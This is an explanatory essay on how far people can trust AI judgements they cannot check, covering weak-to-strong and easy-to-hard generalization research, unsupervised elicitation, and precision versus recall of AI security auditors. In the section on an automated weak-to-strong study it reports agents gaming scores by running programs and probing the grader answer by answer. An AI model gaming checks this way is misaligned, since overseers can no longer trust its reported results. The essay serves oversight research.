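1. A small model learns a task from correct answers.
2. It labels new examples, making some mistakes.
3. A much stronger model, the student, trains on those labels.
4. A copy of the strong model trains on correct answers instead, to show what it could have achieved.

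The main measure is the share of the gap that the student recovers:

(student's accuracy − weak model's accuracy) ÷ (copy's accuracy − weak model's accuracy)

If the weak model scores 60%, the copy 80% and the student 70%, the student has recovered half the gap between the other two. A student that only imitated the weak model would score 60% and recover none of it.

On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its supervisor was about as capable as GPT-2. This rose to nearly 80% when the training also encouraged it to be confident in its own answers, even when they contradicted the supervisor's labels. On chess puzzles, students with the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. When the task was to predict which chatbot replies people prefer, students usually recovered only about 10%. This last result is discouraging for vulnerability reports, because judging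 a report is more like judging replies than like most of the language tasks.

A student model can outperform its supervisor because it already knows a lot from earlier training, and the supervisor's labels mostly show it which knowledge to use. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning things one model knows and the other doesn't. If so, a student that shares its supervisor's mistakes has little chance of correcting them.

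Burns and colleagues gave two reasons why their results might be too optimistic. Future models will probably be very good at predicting what people think, so they may copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's. GPT-4's training data also probably included people's answers to similar questions, but there may be no such examples for questions that are too hard for people.

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) later showed that a strong model can end up less accurate than its weak supervisor when the supervisor labels unfamiliar material. The supervisor was an image classifier trained on ordinary pictures, and it had to label corrupted ones. The strong model did worse than the supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of corruption. The paper's remedy is to use several weak supervisors and have the strong model learn how much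 weight to give each one. The strong model usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor, without seeing any correct answers. This worked much better, but it depends on at least one supervisor coping fairly well with the unfamiliar material.

### A record that didn't transfer

AI systems have since worked on the weak-to-strong problem, and their results are a good test of the argument from track record. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu et al.) reports that two researchers spent a week tuning earlier methods on a test of chat preferences and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine Claude agents then worked on the same test for five days and recovered 97%. Anthropic puts the cost at about $18,000.

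Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' ideas on other tasks. The best one worked on both mathematics and code, but the other worked only on mathematics. They also tried to adapt one of the most successful ideas, which had recovered 78% of the gap in the original test, to Anthropic's production systems and a larger model. The improvement was half a percentage point, too small to distinguish from chance. They suspect that they adapted the idea badly, since they tried only one simple way of getting the larger model's opinion, but anyone who had relied on the 78% would still have expected a much larger improvement.

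The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the problem. The experiment was supposed to measure what a model could learn from a weak supervisor, but when agents had to judge whether programs were correct, some wrote tests and ran the programs instead. Others changed one answer at a time and watched the score to work out the correct answers. None of the researchers had predicted these tricks, and a reader who saw only the scores could not have told which scores the tricks had raised.

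### From easy questions to hard ones

Human supervisors can judge easy cases well but are less reliable on hard ones, so developers could train a system on the easy cases and hope that it stays accurate on the rest. Researchers call this *easy-to-hard generalization*.

Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, tested whether evaluators, models that score solutions, can help with problems harder than those they were trained on. They used competition mathematics problems with five levels of difficulty and trained the evaluators only on levels 1 to 3. Another model then wrote many solutions to each problem, and the evaluator's scores helped choose among them. This improved the results, especially on levels 4 and 5, for which the evaluator's training had included no correct solutions.

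This is good evidence that skill at judging solutions can carry over to harder problems. But an evaluator can help choose the best of many solutions while misjudging a lot of them, so the result doesn't show that people could trust its verdict on a single hard proof.

Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reported less encouraging findings in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, though they trained models to answer questions rather than evaluate answers. They used results from thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question was for models, then divided each of six test sets into ten levels of difficulty. Models trained on one level improved most on neighbouring levels. The benefit shrank as the gap in difficulty grew, and some models did worse than before training.

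They also found that the questions people consider hard are often not the ones that are hard for models. Measures of human difficulty, such as grade level, were mostly poor predictors of how models would do. This weakens the argument from track record, because people mostly check the cases that are easy for people, and a model's mistakes may be in other cases. It also means a case too hard for people to check may be easy for the model.

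### Truth and other patterns

A system can do well on the checked cases by learning something that happens to correlate with the truth in those cases. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested how easily this happens with easy-to-hard methods and with methods that use no correct answers. The methods without correct answers had looked promising because one of them, in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025), had performed as well as training on correct answers on two benchmarks.

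The new tests were deliberately messier. In one, the methods had to pick the correct solution to a school mathematics problem, but the prompt mentioned a character who agreed with a randomly chosen solution. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. In another, the methods had to judge whether political statements were true, and nearly all tracked the statements' political leaning more closely than their truth.

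A third test resembled a security audit. The methods had to tell safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones after training on examples that were almost all safe. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking would score 1. The best method had learned only from easy statements comparing numbers, yet it scored 0.87 with the larger of two Llama models and 0.67 with the smaller. No other method scored above 0.75.

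The methods' confidence was also about as high for political opinions, which have no correct answer, as for mathematics. A user therefore couldn't have relied on it to tell which questions the methods could answer.

These methods were simple and the models are now old, so the exact scores matter little. But Canavan and colleagues warn that when there are no answers to check a method against, its inadequacy "may remain silent until the method fails catastrophically".

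### Training on answers that a program can check

Developers now often train models on mathematics and similar problems where a program can check the answer. This could improve the models' judgement in general, or make them good at checkable problems and worse at everything else.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, compared two kinds of training on the same small model, using 5,000 prompts for each. In one, the model solved mathematics problems and earned a reward for each correct final answer. In the other, it replied to ordinary chat requests, and a *reward model* scored the replies using what it had learned about the kinds of reply people prefer.

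| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Checked mathematics answers | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Scored chat replies | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on checked answers improved replies to open-ended requests only about half as much as training on chat did. The gap remained when a model of the same size was trained on 46 times as many questions with checked answers, drawn from many subjects; it scored 30.3%. Training on chat helped with mathematics and code almost as much as training on checked answers did.

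So these results show little sign that checked training harms a model elsewhere. (One version trained on checked questions from many subjects scored 4.5 points lower than the untrained model on a set of hard science questions, which may be chance.) But the last column shows how often another AI model preferred the replies, not whether they were correct. A convincing but false vulnerability report could score well on that measure. The study therefore doesn't show whether checked training makes a model's judgement more accurate where nobody can check it.

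### Right once, wrong the next time

Most track records count one attempt at each case, which can hide how often a system would fail if someone asked again or changed a detail. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google measured this in *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), using 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details. Each of 18 models answered every question six times.

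The five best models got 96% to 98% of single attempts right. A stricter score measures the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each of a group's four questions four times. The same five models averaged 85.8% on that score. The differences between models also grew. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts (91.2% against 97.8%) but 29.4 points behind on the stricter score (63.0% against 92.4%).

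If GPT-6.2 Astra's mistakes had been spread randomly over all its attempts, its stricter score would have been about 70%. It scored much higher because nearly all its mistakes were on a few questions that it got wrong almost every time. Across all the models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model always got wrong, and the rest came from questions that it sometimes got right. Repeating a question exposes only the inconsistent mistakes.

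Changing the question slightly can expose more errors. When one of the top 12 models made mistakes within a group, it usually got only one of the four questions wrong, so even three correct answers to nearly identical questions don't guarantee a fourth. In one group, 15 of the 18 models got the same version wrong, which would make agreement between them misleading.

Kelly and colleagues chose these questions because earlier models had failed them, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. The failure rates therefore can't be applied to ordinary questions, let alone to software audits. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, but nobody tested them on repeated attempts or on the altered versions.

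The gap between the two scores is a good reason to ask how many times an AI auditor attempted each case in its track record. If it correctly judged a thousand functions once each, nobody knows how many of those verdicts it would repeat on a second run or after a variable was renamed.

### Flaws that a critic leaves out

Checking a critic's reports, however carefully, measures its precision but not its recall. If a critic reports 50 flaws in a program and all of them are real, it could still have missed 450 more, and a sample of its findings would never include them. A critic that never reported one kind of flaw, by accident or because somebody had trained it not to, could still have a perfect record.

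To look for omissions, the auditor instead has to choose functions at random from those the critic passed as sound and have people search them thoroughly. If one function in 1,000 is faulty, a random sample of 299 has a 74% chance of containing no faulty functions. If the sample does include one, the people searching it still have to notice the fault, and they would have had less need for the critic if they could do that reliably.

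### Trusting AI as people trust experts

Despite these problems, it can be reasonable to rely on a track record. Patients rely on doctors whose diagnoses they can't check, and companies rely on security consultants. If a system has usually been right about similar flaws, a maintainer who ignores all its unconfirmed reports will leave many real flaws in place. When the proposed fix is easy and harmless, such as an extra length check, even a mediocre record may justify making it.

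Testers can also build a more thorough track record for an AI system than for any human expert. They can ask a model the same question 16 times and get 16 fresh answers, which they couldn't do with a radiologist. They can also run it on thousands of old cases, or change one detail at a time to see what affects the answer.

But a good record is only part of the reason people trust experts. A doctor has passed exams set by other doctors, works with colleagues who may notice her mistakes, and can lose her licence. People also have a rough idea of which skills go together in other people, so they can assume that someone who solves hard logic puzzles can count the mugs in a picture.

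AI models can do well on questions that people find hard and still fail easier ones. Kelly and colleagues found that the types of question that were harder for people tended to be easier for models. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right, while models had trouble counting objects and reading text in pictures. A good record on difficult work is therefore less reassuring for a model than for a person.

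Human experts also change slowly, whereas a model can change overnight. On the stricter score, Claude Fable 5.1 got 49.7% and its successor, Fable 5.2, got 73.7%. Even the same model's score can vary with its settings. GPT-6.2 Astra's score fell from 92.4% to 74.3% when it used less reasoning before answering. New versions and settings may well be improvements, but someone has to test them before relying on the old record.

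Finally, many people may use the same model. If a popular model overlooks a certain kind of flaw, the flaw could go undetected in thousands of projects, each of which could cite the same excellent record as a reason to trust its audit. A consultant who overlooks it puts only her own clients at risk, and a different consultant may catch it elsewhere.
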